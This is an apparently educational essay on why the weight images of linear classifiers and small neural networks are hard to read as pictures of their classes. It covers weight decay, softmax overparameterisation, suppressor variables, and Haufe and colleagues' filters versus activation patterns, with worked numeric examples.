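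Without weight decay, the easy images keep whatever coefficients they gained in the early steps. With weight decay, the early contributions fade. Once training has fully converged, the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel exactly, which gives

w_k = (1 / (2λN)) Σ_i (y_ik − p_ik) x_i

The random starting values have disappeared, and the probabilities are those of the finished classifier. An image classified correctly with probability 0.99 contributes one fiftieth as much to the template of its own class as one classified correctly with probability 0.5. The finished template is therefore mainly a sum of the images that the classifier still gets wrong or classifies with low confidence.

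*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies the same idea to deep networks, splitting each pre-softmax score into contributions from individual training images. In a linear classifier, training image i contributes (y_ik − p_ik)(x_i · x) / (2λN) to the score of class k for a new image x, and the bias is added separately. A programmer could list the training images with the largest contributions to see where a score came from. The split is only approximate after ordinary training because it requires very precise convergence, which in practice took an extra stage of fine-tuning with a more exact optimiser.

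Hard images can also come to dominate without weight decay if the training set is linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training image right. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that the weights then approach the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. According to UBC's slides on that classifier, it is a sum over only the training examples at the edge of the gap, so removing any of the others would leave it unchanged.

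The full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets are probably not linearly separable, because linear classifiers make many errors on them. A set of a few hundred CIFAR-10 photographs almost always is, because there are far more weights than images. Even then, the weights approach the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly, as Soudry and colleagues showed, so a template at the end of normal training still contains a good deal of the average-like pattern from early in training.

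### The ship, the car and the horse

The CS231n notes use three CIFAR-10 classes to explain what templates look like, and all three show the limit of having a single template per class.

Ships vary in shape, colour and position, but many photographs of them contain water. According to *Linear Classification*, the ship template should have positive weights on blue, particularly at the sides of the image, and negative weights on red and green. Such a template mostly describes the surroundings of ships, so a classifier relying on it would probably give a high ship score to a photograph of empty sea.

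The car template has to cover cars of every colour seen from every side, and in the course's example it came out red. The course notes say this hints that CIFAR-10 has more red cars than cars of any other colour. It may, but the first training step can produce a reddish template even if it doesn't. Suppose 40 per cent of cars are white at some pixel, 40 per cent are black and 20 per cent are pure red. The average car there has red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. If the average over all classes is 0.5 in each channel, the difference is 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, which appears reddish in a zero-centred display. Red is the least common colour in this example, but it shows up in the template because the white and black cars average out to the same grey as the average over all classes.

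The horse template seems to have two heads, one on each side, because some horses in the dataset face left and others face right. This follows from the form of the score, which gives a half-and-half blend of two images the average of their scores. If "horse" scores 2 points higher than "dog" on a left-facing horse and 4 points higher on a right-facing one, it scores 3 points higher on the blend, which shows an animal with two faint heads. The same holds for every other class, so no choice of weights could make the classifier label both original images "horse" without also labeling the blend "horse".

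Li and colleagues draw some classes that a linear classifier cannot separate. In one two-input plot, the first class fills two opposite quadrants and the second class fills the other two. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to the first class, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) belong to the second. Both pairs have the midpoint (0, 0). A linear classifier that assigns two points to the same class also assigns their midpoint to it, so getting all four points right would require assigning (0, 0) to both classes. Li and colleagues also draw a class with three separate clusters. Cars seen from the front, the side and the back may form such clusters, with images of other classes between them. According to the CS231n notes, a network with a hidden layer could have one unit for green cars facing left and another for blue cars facing the front, and add their outputs to the car score.

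### Only differences between templates count

Adding the same image a to all ten templates of a softmax classifier changes every score by the same amount, a · x. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities don't change. *Unsupervised Feature Learning and Deep Learning Tutorial* proves this for any number of classes and calls the classifier overparameterized, because many different sets of weights make identical predictions.

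Adding the same bright picture of an 8 to all ten MNIST templates would make each of them show a clear 8, but it would not change the classifier's probabilities. A shape that appears in every template may therefore have no effect on the classification.

The difference between two templates does have a fixed meaning, because the added image cancels:

log (p_j / p_k) = (w_j − w_k) · x + b_j − b_k

A single image of w_4 − w_9 shows how a classifier separates 4 from 9 more clearly than comparing the two templates by eye. Ten classes have 45 such pairs. With two classes there is only one, and the Edinburgh notes show that softmax then reduces to logistic regression, which normally stores just the difference as a single weight vector.

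A positive weight in one template doesn't even guarantee that a brighter pixel makes the class more probable, since another class may have a larger weight there. For a small increase in pixel j, the probability of class k changes at the rate

p_k × (w_kj − Σ_c p_c w_cj)

Brightening a pixel slightly raises a class's probability if the class's weight there is above the average of all the classes' weights at that pixel, with each class counted according to its current probability. Suppose three classes have weights of 0.5, 0.8 and −0.1 at a pixel. If their probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.62, so brightening the pixel slightly lowers the first class's probability even though its weight is positive. On another image, where the probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the average is 0.35, and the same change raises the first class's probability.

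Training without weight decay never changes the part that the templates share. For any training image, the ten values of y_ik − p_ik add up to zero, because the labels and the probabilities each add up to 1. The changes that the image makes to a pixel's ten weights therefore cancel out, so the sum of those weights keeps its starting value throughout training.

Weight decay shrinks this sum towards zero by multiplying it by 1 − 2ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that factor is 0.9999, which leaves 37 per cent of the starting sum after 10,000 steps and less than 1 per cent after 50,000. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived an exponential decay for the sum and found that it matched measurements almost exactly in the final layer of VGG-16, a large convolutional network they trained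 on small photographs.

The penalty has this effect because a shared image makes the squared weights larger without improving the predictions. Among all the equivalent sets of templates, the squared weights are smallest in the set whose ten weights add up to zero at every pixel. According to the Edinburgh notes, adding a penalty leaves one best setting of the weights. Each template then shows how its class differs from the average of all ten templates. A programmer who trained without weight decay can get the same form by subtracting the average of the ten templates from each one, which changes no prediction.

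### Evidence against a class

The dark centre in the template of 0 marks where ink counts against the digit being a zero. Such areas can matter as much as the bright ones, but people who view a template as a photograph of the class tend to miss them.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, an empty pixel contributes nothing to the score, whatever its weight. An empty centre therefore adds nothing to the score for the digit 0 and only avoids the deduction that ink on negative weights would cause. If preprocessing subtracts the mean, the empty centre appears to add to the score. For example, a pixel with a weight of −0.5 and a mean of 0.4 originally contributes 0 when empty and −0.5 when full. After the mean is subtracted, it contributes −0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = 0.2 when empty and −0.3 when full. In both cases, filling the pixel lowers the score by 0.5, and the bias makes up for the constant difference of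 0.2.

What a weight's sign means also depends on the other templates. If the weight for 0 at some pixel is −0.2 and all the other classes have −0.5 there, ink at that pixel makes a zero more probable. This can't happen if the ten weights add up to zero, because a negative weight is then below their average. Ink there can still favour 0 over a class with a more negative weight.

### What a single weight says exactly

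A template is an unreliable portrait of its class, but each of its weights has an exact meaning. If pixel j changes by an amount δ and nothing else changes, the score of class k changes by

w_kj × δ

Because the score is linear, changing a pixel in any input image changes the score by the pixel's weight times the size of the change. If the weight is 0.3, raising the pixel from 0.2 to 0.7 adds 0.15 to the score. When several pixels change, their effects add up.

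In their University of Massachusetts lecture slides, *Adversarial examples, texture synthesis, and style transfer*, Maji and Gan (2024) use ten numbers to show how quickly small effects add up. Their classifier has two classes and no bias. It computes a single score, and the probability of class 1 is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
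| Input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Weight | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Change to the input | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The original score is

−2 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 − 2 + 1 − 4 − 5 + 1 = −3

so the probability of class 1 is about 0.05. The changes in the last row move each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight, so the first input falls from 2 to 1.5 and the third rises from 3 to 3.5. Every one of these moves adds 0.5 to the score, for a total of 5. The new score is 2, and the probability of class 1 rises to about 0.88.

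In general, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With more inputs, each can change less for the same effect. Maji and Gan point out that a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight were still 1 or −1, changing each input by about 0.00003 would add 5 to the score. They present the example alongside an argument by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) that neural networks are vulnerable to such alterations mainly because they behave so linearly. One response is adversarial training, which includes altered images of this kind in the training set. With ten classes, the same procedure can change the answer from class j to class k, using w_k − w_j instead of the single weight vector.

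Drawn as an image of two rows and five columns, the ten weights would be black and white squares that look like noise to most people. Changing the inputs to follow this pattern nevertheless reversed the classifier's decision. Random changes of the same size affect the score far less, because their contributions mostly cancel. With ten weights of equal size, following the pattern changes the score about three times as much as a typical random change does, and with the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10, about 55 times as much. This helps explain how a classifier can work well on ordinary photographs while its templates look noisy, though it also matters that neighbouring pixels tend to vary together.

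Some of the noise in a template is left over from the random starting weights, as in the corners of an MNIST template trained without weight decay. These leftover weights affect the score in the same way as learned ones. If a corner pixel still has its starting weight of 0.05 and a new image has a fully inked speck there, the speck adds 0.05 to the score.

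## Why useful weights need not look like the class

Leftover starting weights explain only part of the noise in a template. Even a fully trained linear classifier that started from zero can have large weights on pixels that carry no information about the class, because those weights help correct the values of other pixels. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and drew the weights as maps of the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why such maps mislead and gives a formula for converting them into more readable ones. Its argument applies unchanged to pixels.

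### Pixels that only cancel

The simplest case has two measurements:

x1 = s + d

x2 = d

The signal s depends on the class, and the *distractor* d is variation unrelated to it. Suppose s is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while d varies by tens. A value of 21 for x1 could then come from s = 1 and d = 20 or from s = −1 and d = 22, so x1 alone is nearly useless for identifying the class. Subtracting x2 recovers the signal exactly, since x1 − x2 = s. The best weights are therefore (1, −1), which are equal in magnitude even though x2 is unrelated to the class.

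Statisticians call a measurement like x2 a suppressor variable. It can't predict the answer by itself, but it improves a prediction by removing noise from another measurement.

Pen thickness could play this role in handwritten digits. Ink at the top of a 4 or a 9 may mean the writer closed the loop, which favours 9, or only that the pen was thick. Both digits have a vertical stroke, and a pixel at its edge contains ink mainly when the pen is thick. A classifier could use that pixel to correct for pen thickness at the top, and its template for 9 would then have a negative weight on the edge of a stroke that nearly every 9 has.

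Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a more general version. If x1 = a s + d1 r and x2 = d2 r, where r is the distractor, the weights that recover s are

w1 = 1 / a

w2 = −d1 / (a d2)

With a = 1, d1 = 1 and d2 = 0.1, the weights are 1 and −10. The suppressor's weight is ten times that of the signal pixel in magnitude because the suppressor records the distractor only a tenth as strongly, so the classifier must multiply it by ten before subtracting. If d2 is −0.1 instead, w2 becomes +10. Neither the sign nor the size of w2 carries information about the class.

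Wilming and colleagues describe how a doctor might misread a classifier's weights. Suppose the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A classifier can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees a large weight on sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

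### A worked example with two noisy pixels

Exact cancellation is rare, because real measurements rarely contain a clean copy of the distractor. Haufe and colleagues therefore work through a second example, in which both measurements are noisy. The two classes have normal (Gaussian) distributions with these means:

μ₊ = (1.5, 0)

μ₋ = (−1.5, 0)

Both classes have the same covariance matrix, written Σ (here the letter stands for a matrix and not for a sum):

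Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The numbers on the diagonal are the variances of x1 and x2 within a class, and −0.30 is their covariance. The classes differ by 3 in x1 and not at all in x2.

For this kind of data, the best possible classifier is linear, and its weights are proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.063, so the inverse is

Σ⁻¹ = [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02] / 0.063

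Multiplying it by the mean difference (3, 0) gives the weights (7.14, 14.29), which are proportional to (1, 2). The second measurement gets twice the weight of the first, although only the first contains information about the class.

The factor of 2 comes from predicting the noise in x1. Within a class, x1 tends to be low when x2 is high, and the best linear guess of that noise is −0.30 / 0.15 = −2 times x2. Subtracting this guess from x1 gives x1 + 2x2. The table compares this score with each measurement alone. The correlations with the class label come from Haufe and colleagues, and the error rates follow from the means and variances.

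| Score | Difference between class means | Variance within a class | Correlation with the label | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 6.9% |
| x2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 50% |
| x1 + 2x2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.0% |

The exact correlation for x2 is zero, and the 0.04 is sampling error. Adding 2x2 leaves the gap between the classes at 3 but removes more than half of the noise variance, which cuts the error rate from about 7 per cent to 1 per cent. Deleting x2 because it looked irrelevant would lose that improvement.

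### Why templates contain so much fine detail

The formula w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋) works for any number of pixels. With ten classes, it gives the difference between two templates, such as w_4 − w_9. It is exact only if every class is Gaussian with the same covariance. Digits and photographs don't meet this condition, but the formula is still a good guide to the weights that training on images tends to produce.

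Rewriting the formula in terms of the directions of variation shows where the noisy look comes from. Let u_1, u_2 and so on be the eigenvectors of Σ. Each is a pattern of pixels of length 1, and λ_i is the variance of the images along pattern u_i. If Δ is the difference between the class means, then

w = (u_1 · Δ / λ_1) u_1 + (u_2 · Δ / λ_2) u_2 + …

Each term divides the part of the class difference along one pattern by the variance along that pattern. A small class difference along a pattern can therefore produce a large weight if the images hardly vary along it.

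The Gaussian example has two such directions:

| Direction | Variance | Class difference along it | Difference divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, −0.30) | 1.113 | 2.86 | 2.6 |
| (0.30, 0.95) | 0.057 | 0.89 | 15.8 |

Most of the class difference lies along the high-variance direction, but after the division, the low-variance direction has six times the influence, so the weight vector points mostly along it.

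In images, the low-variance directions are mostly fine-grained patterns, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. If two neighbours each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 1.9 along the direction where both brighten and 0.1 along the direction where one brightens and the other darkens. The difference grows with more pixels. In a long row where the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 with each step, the variance is about 19 along a uniform brightening and about 1/19 along a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels. Dividing by the variance therefore favours the alternating pattern over the uniform one by a factor of 361. In a two-dimensional image with the same correlations in both directions, the factor for a checkerboard is 361², or about 130,000.

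Class averages are blurry, so they contain little fine detail, but dividing by the variance can make that detail dominate the template. Some of the detail helps the classifier cancel large, smooth variations such as lighting, and some is only sampling error. Suppose two classes have the same true mean along a direction with variance λ. With n training images per class, their averages will still differ there by roughly √(2λ/n), and dividing by λ turns this difference into a weight of about √(2/(nλ)). For 5,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10, this weight is about 0.005 for the uniform pattern and 0.09 for the alternating one, so the random errors in the template are 19 times larger in the finest pattern than in the smoothest.

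A grainy template may therefore contain both real corrections and sampling errors that look alike. Training a second classifier on different images helps separate them, since only the real corrections should reappear.

### Weights that training never changes

The formula is undefined for a direction with no variance because it would divide by zero. The result of gradient descent in that direction depends on the starting weights.

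A pixel that is zero in every training image keeps its starting weight, as happens at the border of an MNIST template. If a pixel is always white, its weight changes in the same way as a bias, unless preprocessing subtracts the mean and makes the pixel zero in every image.

Training data can also leave combinations of weights undetermined, although the effect is easiest to see in single pixels. Suppose two pixels have equal values in every training image, and their weights start at 0.03 and −0.02. Every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the data determine only their sum, and the weights still differ by 0.05 at the end of training.

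The total change in a template is always a weighted sum of the training images (a member of their span). Training therefore doesn't change how much the template contains of any pattern at right angles to every training image. With 500 CIFAR-10 photographs and 3,072 inputs, training leaves the amounts of at least 2,572 independent patterns unchanged. These amounts don't affect the scores of the training images, but they do affect the score of a new image that contains some of those patterns.

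Training on a full-size dataset changes a template along almost all patterns, but very slowly along those in which the training images vary little. With a squared-error loss, the noise in the starting weights fades at a rate proportional to that variance. In the row of pixels above, noise in the alternating pattern would take 361 times as many steps to fade by the same factor as noise in the uniform one. Starting noise therefore lasts longest in fine-grained patterns, where it looks much like the detail that full training would produce.

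Weight decay gradually removes these leftovers. A programmer training without it can save the starting weights and subtract them from the final ones. The remaining image contains only what training added, and the MNIST border becomes exactly zero.

### From filter to activation pattern

Subtracting the starting weights doesn't remove the effect of distractors on the weights, because the classifier learned to cancel them. Haufe and colleagues leave the weights as they are and compute a second image from them. They distinguish the *filter*, the weight vector applied to the pixels, from the *activation pattern*, which describes how the pixels vary with the filter's output.

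Let ŝ = Wᵀx be the outputs of one or more filters, with one filter in each column of W, and assume that the mean of x is zero. The aim is to describe the images as

x = A ŝ + ε

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiplying both sides by ŝᵀ and averaging over the images removes the remainder. On the left, the average of xŝᵀ is Σ_x W, where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the pixels over all images. On the right, it is AΣ_ŝ, where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. Solving for A gives

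A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

For a single filter, the activation pattern at pixel j is simply

a_j = covariance of x_j and ŝ / variance of ŝ

This is also the slope from an ordinary regression of the pixel on the output. It gives the average change in the pixel's value across the dataset when the classifier's output rises by 1.

The Gaussian example shows the effect. Σ_x covers both classes together, so it includes the variation between their means. With equally large classes, this adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x1:

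Σ_x = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

Multiplying the covariance matrix by w = (1, 2) gives (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0). Dividing by the variance of the output, which is also 2.67, gives the activation pattern (1, 0). The suppressor's entry is 0, so only the measurement that differs between the classes appears in the pattern.

Haufe and colleagues require the outputs to be linearly independent, but when a ten-class softmax classifier is trained to full convergence with weight decay, the ten weights at each pixel add up to zero. The ten scores then add up to a constant, and Σ_ŝ has no inverse. Taking one pair of classes at a time avoids the problem, because a difference such as w_4 − w_9 is a single filter with a single output. Another option is to leave out Σ_ŝ⁻¹ and draw the covariance of every pixel with each class score, but the images for classes with correlated scores then overlap.

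A filter shows how the score changes when a pixel is altered, while an activation pattern shows where the images differ when the score is high. In the Gaussian example, raising x2 by 0.5 raises the score by 1, even though the activation pattern is zero at x2. Haufe and colleagues compare a surgeon, who must find the brain tissue that serves some function, with an engineer building a device that paralysed patients control by brain activity. The engineer needs good filters, but a surgeon who used the same filters as a map could cut in the wrong place.

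A pixel can also have a weight of zero and still vary strongly with the class. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for Alzheimer's disease that reaches its best accuracy using only a few brain regions, even though the disease may affect others. The activation pattern would show those other regions if they vary with the classifier's output.

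Activation patterns can't separate an object from its usual surroundings. Water appears in many photographs of ships, so a ship score that rises with ships will also tend to rise with water. The water will then appear in the activation pattern even if the classifier gives it no weight.

A more serious objection to the method is that the activation pattern can sometimes be computed without training a classifier. If the weights are exactly Σ_x⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋), multiplying them by Σ_x returns μ₊ − μ₋, the difference between the two class averages. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that for least-squares classifiers, the activation pattern adds nothing to a separate comparison of each measurement with the label. The equivalence isn't exact for classifiers trained with a penalty or a different loss, such as cross-entropy. Their activation patterns depend on what they learned, but for a good linear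 classifier the pattern will probably still look much like a difference of averages.

Haufe and colleagues tested both kinds of image on simulated data with 64 measurements in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal occupied two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor occupied the upper left and upper right corners. The data were 10 per cent signal, 60 per cent distractor and 30 per cent other noise. The researchers trained logistic regression on 100 datasets of 1,000 examples each. The filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Their correlation with the true signal pattern was only 0.44, and two kinds of penalty on the weights raised it to 0.65 and 0.76 without removing the false blob. The activation patterns reached correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 and varied much less from one dataset to the next.

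Haufe and colleagues found the same contrast in real recordings. They extracted five brain rhythms from 59 scalp electrodes on a person sitting with closed eyes in a parked car. The filters were fine-grained, while the activation patterns were smooth. A model with a single electrical source in the brain reproduced every activation pattern with a correlation of at least 0.96, but its correlation with the filters never exceeded 0.56. This is better evidence than the simulation that activation patterns can recover something real, because the researchers hadn't created the data from sources they had chosen.

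### When the weights do resemble the signal

A filter and its activation pattern have the same shape if the pixels are uncorrelated and equally variable, because Σ_x then only rescales the weights. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion geometrically in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. In their example, the signal lies along (1, 0) and the distractor along (1, 1). The filter must be perpendicular to the distractor and output 1 for the signal, so it is (1, −1). Turning the distractor to (1, 2) changes the filter to (1, −0.5). If the distractor stays at (1, 1) and the signal turns to (1, 0.5), the filter only lengthens, to (2, −2).

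A single distractor determines the filter's direction when there are only two pixels, but with hundreds of pixels it rules out only one direction, and the filter can still match the signal in the others. Kindermans and colleagues add that if the noise has no structure, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the smallest filter that extracts the signal points in the same direction as the signal. Templates should therefore look most like their classes when the images contain few strong distractors.

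Kindermans and colleagues also extended activation patterns to deep networks with a method called PatternNet, which they tested on VGG-16 using labelled photographs from ImageNet. For each unit, they removed the estimated signal from the input and measured how well a linear formula could still predict the unit's output from the rest. In the first layer, removing the part of the input along the weight vector took away some of the information about the output, which suggests that weight vectors and patterns are fairly similar there. In higher layers, using the weight vectors removed little more information than using random directions, while using the patterns removed much more.

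The simple covariance formula did less well in a second test. The researchers replaced patches of a photograph with their average colour, starting with the patches each method marked as most important, and measured how fast the network's confidence in its answer fell. The covariance patterns did worse than the weights themselves, while a version with separate patterns for positive and negative outputs did best by a wide margin. The formula that solves the linear case evidently needs changes before it works in a network with ReLUs.

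Researchers disagree about how often the weights of an ordinary linear classifier are misleading. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the examples from Haufe and colleagues all had weak signals and strong noise. They took five minutes of recordings from electrodes inside the skull of a resting patient with epilepsy and kept the 38 channels with good data. They invented an experiment with two conditions, leaving 60 trials of one and 56 of the other, and added an artificial signal to some channels in the first condition. They used 285 combinations, varying the number of channels with a signal from 2 to 38 and the strength of the signal from 1 to 8 times the background variation.

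Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained two linear classifiers on each combination. One was a support vector machine, which is fitted to leave a wide gap between the classes. The other grouped the weights by channel and left out most groups. They compared the weights with the signal they had added, using a cosine measure, and took higher values to mean closer agreement.

| Classifier | Agreement at single time points | Agreement by channel |
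|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Grouped by channel | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Channels without a signal sometimes ranked high when the signal was weak, but not when it was strong. In most combinations, such a channel was unlikely to be among the ten with the largest weights. The researchers concluded that weight maps can sometimes stand in for the true difference between conditions, but that it isn't easy to know whether they do for a given dataset.

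The result shows that large misleading weights are not inevitable, but it is weaker evidence about photographs. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda used one patient's recordings and, as they note, never varied the correlations between channels, which produce suppressors. They also placed the artificial signal without regard to the background noise. When the signal is several times stronger than the noise, a classifier gains little from cancelling the noise. A linear classifier labels only about a third of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the signal in those pixels must be weak compared with other variation. MNIST is easier to classify, and its templates are correspondingly easier to recognise.

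### Suppressors in test images

Researchers have since built image datasets to measure how often explanations point to the wrong pixels. These datasets are artificial, so the correct pixels are known in advance.

Wilming and colleagues used 8 × 8 images with the same arrangement of blobs as Haufe and colleagues, and varied the strength of the signal. They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets and counted a pixel as important only if its value depended statistically on the class. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were nearly perfect, yet the weights still marked the upper right corner as important, although only the distractor appeared there. Several popular explanation methods did the same, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one image and presents that model's weights. Some methods gave the distractor's corner more importance than the lower left corner, which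 contained only signal and noise. Activation patterns showed both signal blobs and almost nothing in the right half of the image.

The scoring rule favours activation patterns because it measures how well a pattern shows where the classes differ, rather than which pixels the classifier uses. The weights in the upper right corner are correct about which pixels the classifier uses, since changing those pixels changes the classifier's score. The experiment is strong evidence against reading weights as a map of the class, which is how most people read a template, but it gives no reason to doubt that weights can predict how changing a pixel affects the score.

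Suppressors don't have to occupy a separate region of the image. In the benchmark *XAI-TRIS* (2023), each image contains Tetris-like shapes made of four blocks on a noisy background. One version smooths the background so that neighbouring pixels are correlated. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for testing explanation methods, explains that a background pixel just outside the shape then resembles the background hidden under it, so a classifier can use that pixel to subtract the hidden background. *XAI-TRIS* notes that many earlier tests lacked realistic correlations of this kind between objects and backgrounds. Almost every photograph has such correlations, so suppressor pixels are probably common in CIFAR-10 too.

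Removing the correlations between pixels before training can reduce the problem they cause. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried five whitening and related methods with 16 explanation methods on 8 × 8 images from this benchmark. Sphering, their name for ZCA whitening, and two close relatives worked best, bringing the average scores nearly up to those for uncorrelated backgrounds. The improvement varied a lot between explanation methods, and Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening gives no fundamental protection against suppressors.

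In the Gaussian example, ZCA whitening with Σ_x changes the best weights from (1, 2) to a multiple of (1, 0.38), so the suppressor's weight is much smaller but still not zero. Along each direction of variation, the whitened weights are the class difference divided by the square root of the variance, while the raw weights are the class difference divided by the variance. An image of the whitened weights therefore lies between the filter and the activation pattern, and looks less grainy than the filter.

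Clark and colleagues found that only partial regression, one of their five methods, completely removes the suppressor in a two-pixel problem. It replaces each pixel with what remains after subtracting the value predicted from the other pixels. In the Gaussian example, it turns x1 into x1 + 2x2, which is already the best classifier, so the new x2 gets no weight. The preprocessing now does the cancelling that the weights did before, and converting back to raw pixels would restore the weights (1, 2). On the 8 × 8 images, partial regression was among the least effective methods, and Clark and colleagues don't expect its success with two pixels to carry over to more.

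Other recent work extends these ideas beyond linear classifiers. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) summarises results showing that many popular explanation methods assign importance to suppressors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose fitting a linear model around one image, as LIME does, and then using similar training images to convert its weights into an activation pattern. They report fewer false positives than other methods on nonlinear versions of the Tetris-like images.

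One of their examples also shows a weakness in judging each pixel by its own relation to the class. In that example, the class depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign, and each signal reaches a different input. Neither input alone is statistically related to the class, so the rule that Wilming and colleagues used would count both as unimportant, although no classifier could solve the problem without them.

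## Why the first hidden layer is harder to read than a class template

A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, just as a class score does, so its weight image can contain the same cancelling weights and noise left over from initialization as a class template. The hidden layer also adds its own difficulties, even in a network small enough to draw on one page.

### Forty hidden units on MNIST

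The network in scikit-learn's perceptron example has 784 inputs, 40 hidden units with ReLUs and ten outputs. That makes 31,360 weights in the first layer, 400 in the second and 50 biases. The code trains on 21,000 of the 70,000 digits and tests on the rest. It uses a learning rate of 0.2 and a very weak weight penalty, and stops after eight passes through the training images, well before convergence, so that the script runs in about six seconds. By then the loss has fallen from 0.44 to 0.055, and the network labels 98.6 per cent of the training images and 95.3 per cent of the test images correctly.

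Its weight images look much less orderly than one might expect from that accuracy. Most have a slightly grainy grey border around a tangle of light and dark patches. Some patches resemble a stroke or an arc, but none of the images shows a clear digit. The grain in the border is mostly left over from the random starting weights. With the library's default batches of 200 images, eight passes amount to 840 training steps, during which a penalty this weak shrinks an unused weight by well under 1 per cent. According to the example, longer training would make the images much smoother.

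The first-layer weights of other small MNIST networks are similarly hard to read. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, a lesson from a mathematics channel, examines a network with two hidden layers of 16 units that classifies about 96 per cent of new digits correctly. Its first-layer weight images look almost random, with a few loose patterns, although an earlier lesson had suggested that the layer might detect small edges. ml4a's *looking inside neural nets*, an online textbook chapter, finds slightly more structure in the weight images of a network with a single hidden layer of ten units. Some resemble invented digits, and others resemble half loops, diagonal lines or holes.

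### A hidden unit has no label

Unlike a template, a hidden unit belongs to no class, and its effect on each class depends on its outgoing weights. Let w_uj be the weight from pixel j to unit u, and v_ku the weight from unit u to the score of class k. While the unit is active, brightening pixel j by δ changes the score of class k, through this unit, by

v_ku × w_uj × δ

A dark spot in a hidden unit's weight image, where the weights are negative, can count in favour of a class if the unit's outgoing weight to that class is also negative. The same spot usually counts for some classes and against others, because each unit has ten outgoing weights, one per class. As with class templates, only the differences between those ten weights affect the classification.

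ml4a handles this by drawing the outgoing weights as bars below the ten weight images. In its network, the score for 0 has positive weights on units with bright rims and negative weights on units with bright centres, while the score for 1 is nearly the reverse. Neither fact is visible in the weight images alone.

Igarashi, Yee and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of cavitation position on the velocity of a laser-induced microjet*, analysed the signs of the weights in a network with only five hidden units. They fired a laser into a thin tube of liquid 1,000 times, photographed the bubbles that formed, and trained the network to tell the fastest quarter of the resulting jets from the slowest quarter. On average, it classified 99.2 per cent of test images correctly. Three of the five weight images were almost entirely zero, and the other two were near opposites, with one positive where the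 other was negative. These two units also had outgoing weights of opposite sign, so both pushed the answer in the same direction.

To read the clearer of the two images, the researchers had to combine three signs. Bubbles are dark in the photographs, so a bubble lowers the pixel values, and where the weight is positive, this lowers the unit's output. The unit's outgoing weight to "slow" is also positive, so a lower output makes "slow" less likely. Positive weights therefore mark places where bubbles go with fast jets, even though a high output from the unit favours "slow". The researchers also counted the bubbles in one region with positive weights, close to the laser's focus, and found 227 in the photographs of the 250 fastest jets and 3 in those of the 250 slowest.

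This network was probably easy to read because it was close to linear. If two units have weighted sums z and −z and outgoing weights v and −v, their joint contribution is

v ReLU(z) − v ReLU(−z) = v z

The nonlinearities of the two ReLUs cancel out, leaving an ordinary linear score. Igarashi and colleagues used a variant of the ReLU that lets through 1 per cent of each negative value, which multiplies the result by 1.01. Because three units were nearly unused, the network in effect had a single template.

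A single ReLU unit doesn't have this symmetry, because reversing the signs of both its weight image and its outgoing weight changes its contribution to the score. Suppose the weighted sum is 2 on one image and −2 on another. With an outgoing weight of −1, the unit contributes −2 on the first image and 0 on the second. After both reversals, it contributes 0 on the first and 2 on the second. The original unit lowers the score when its pattern is present, while the reversed unit raises the score when the opposite pattern is present.

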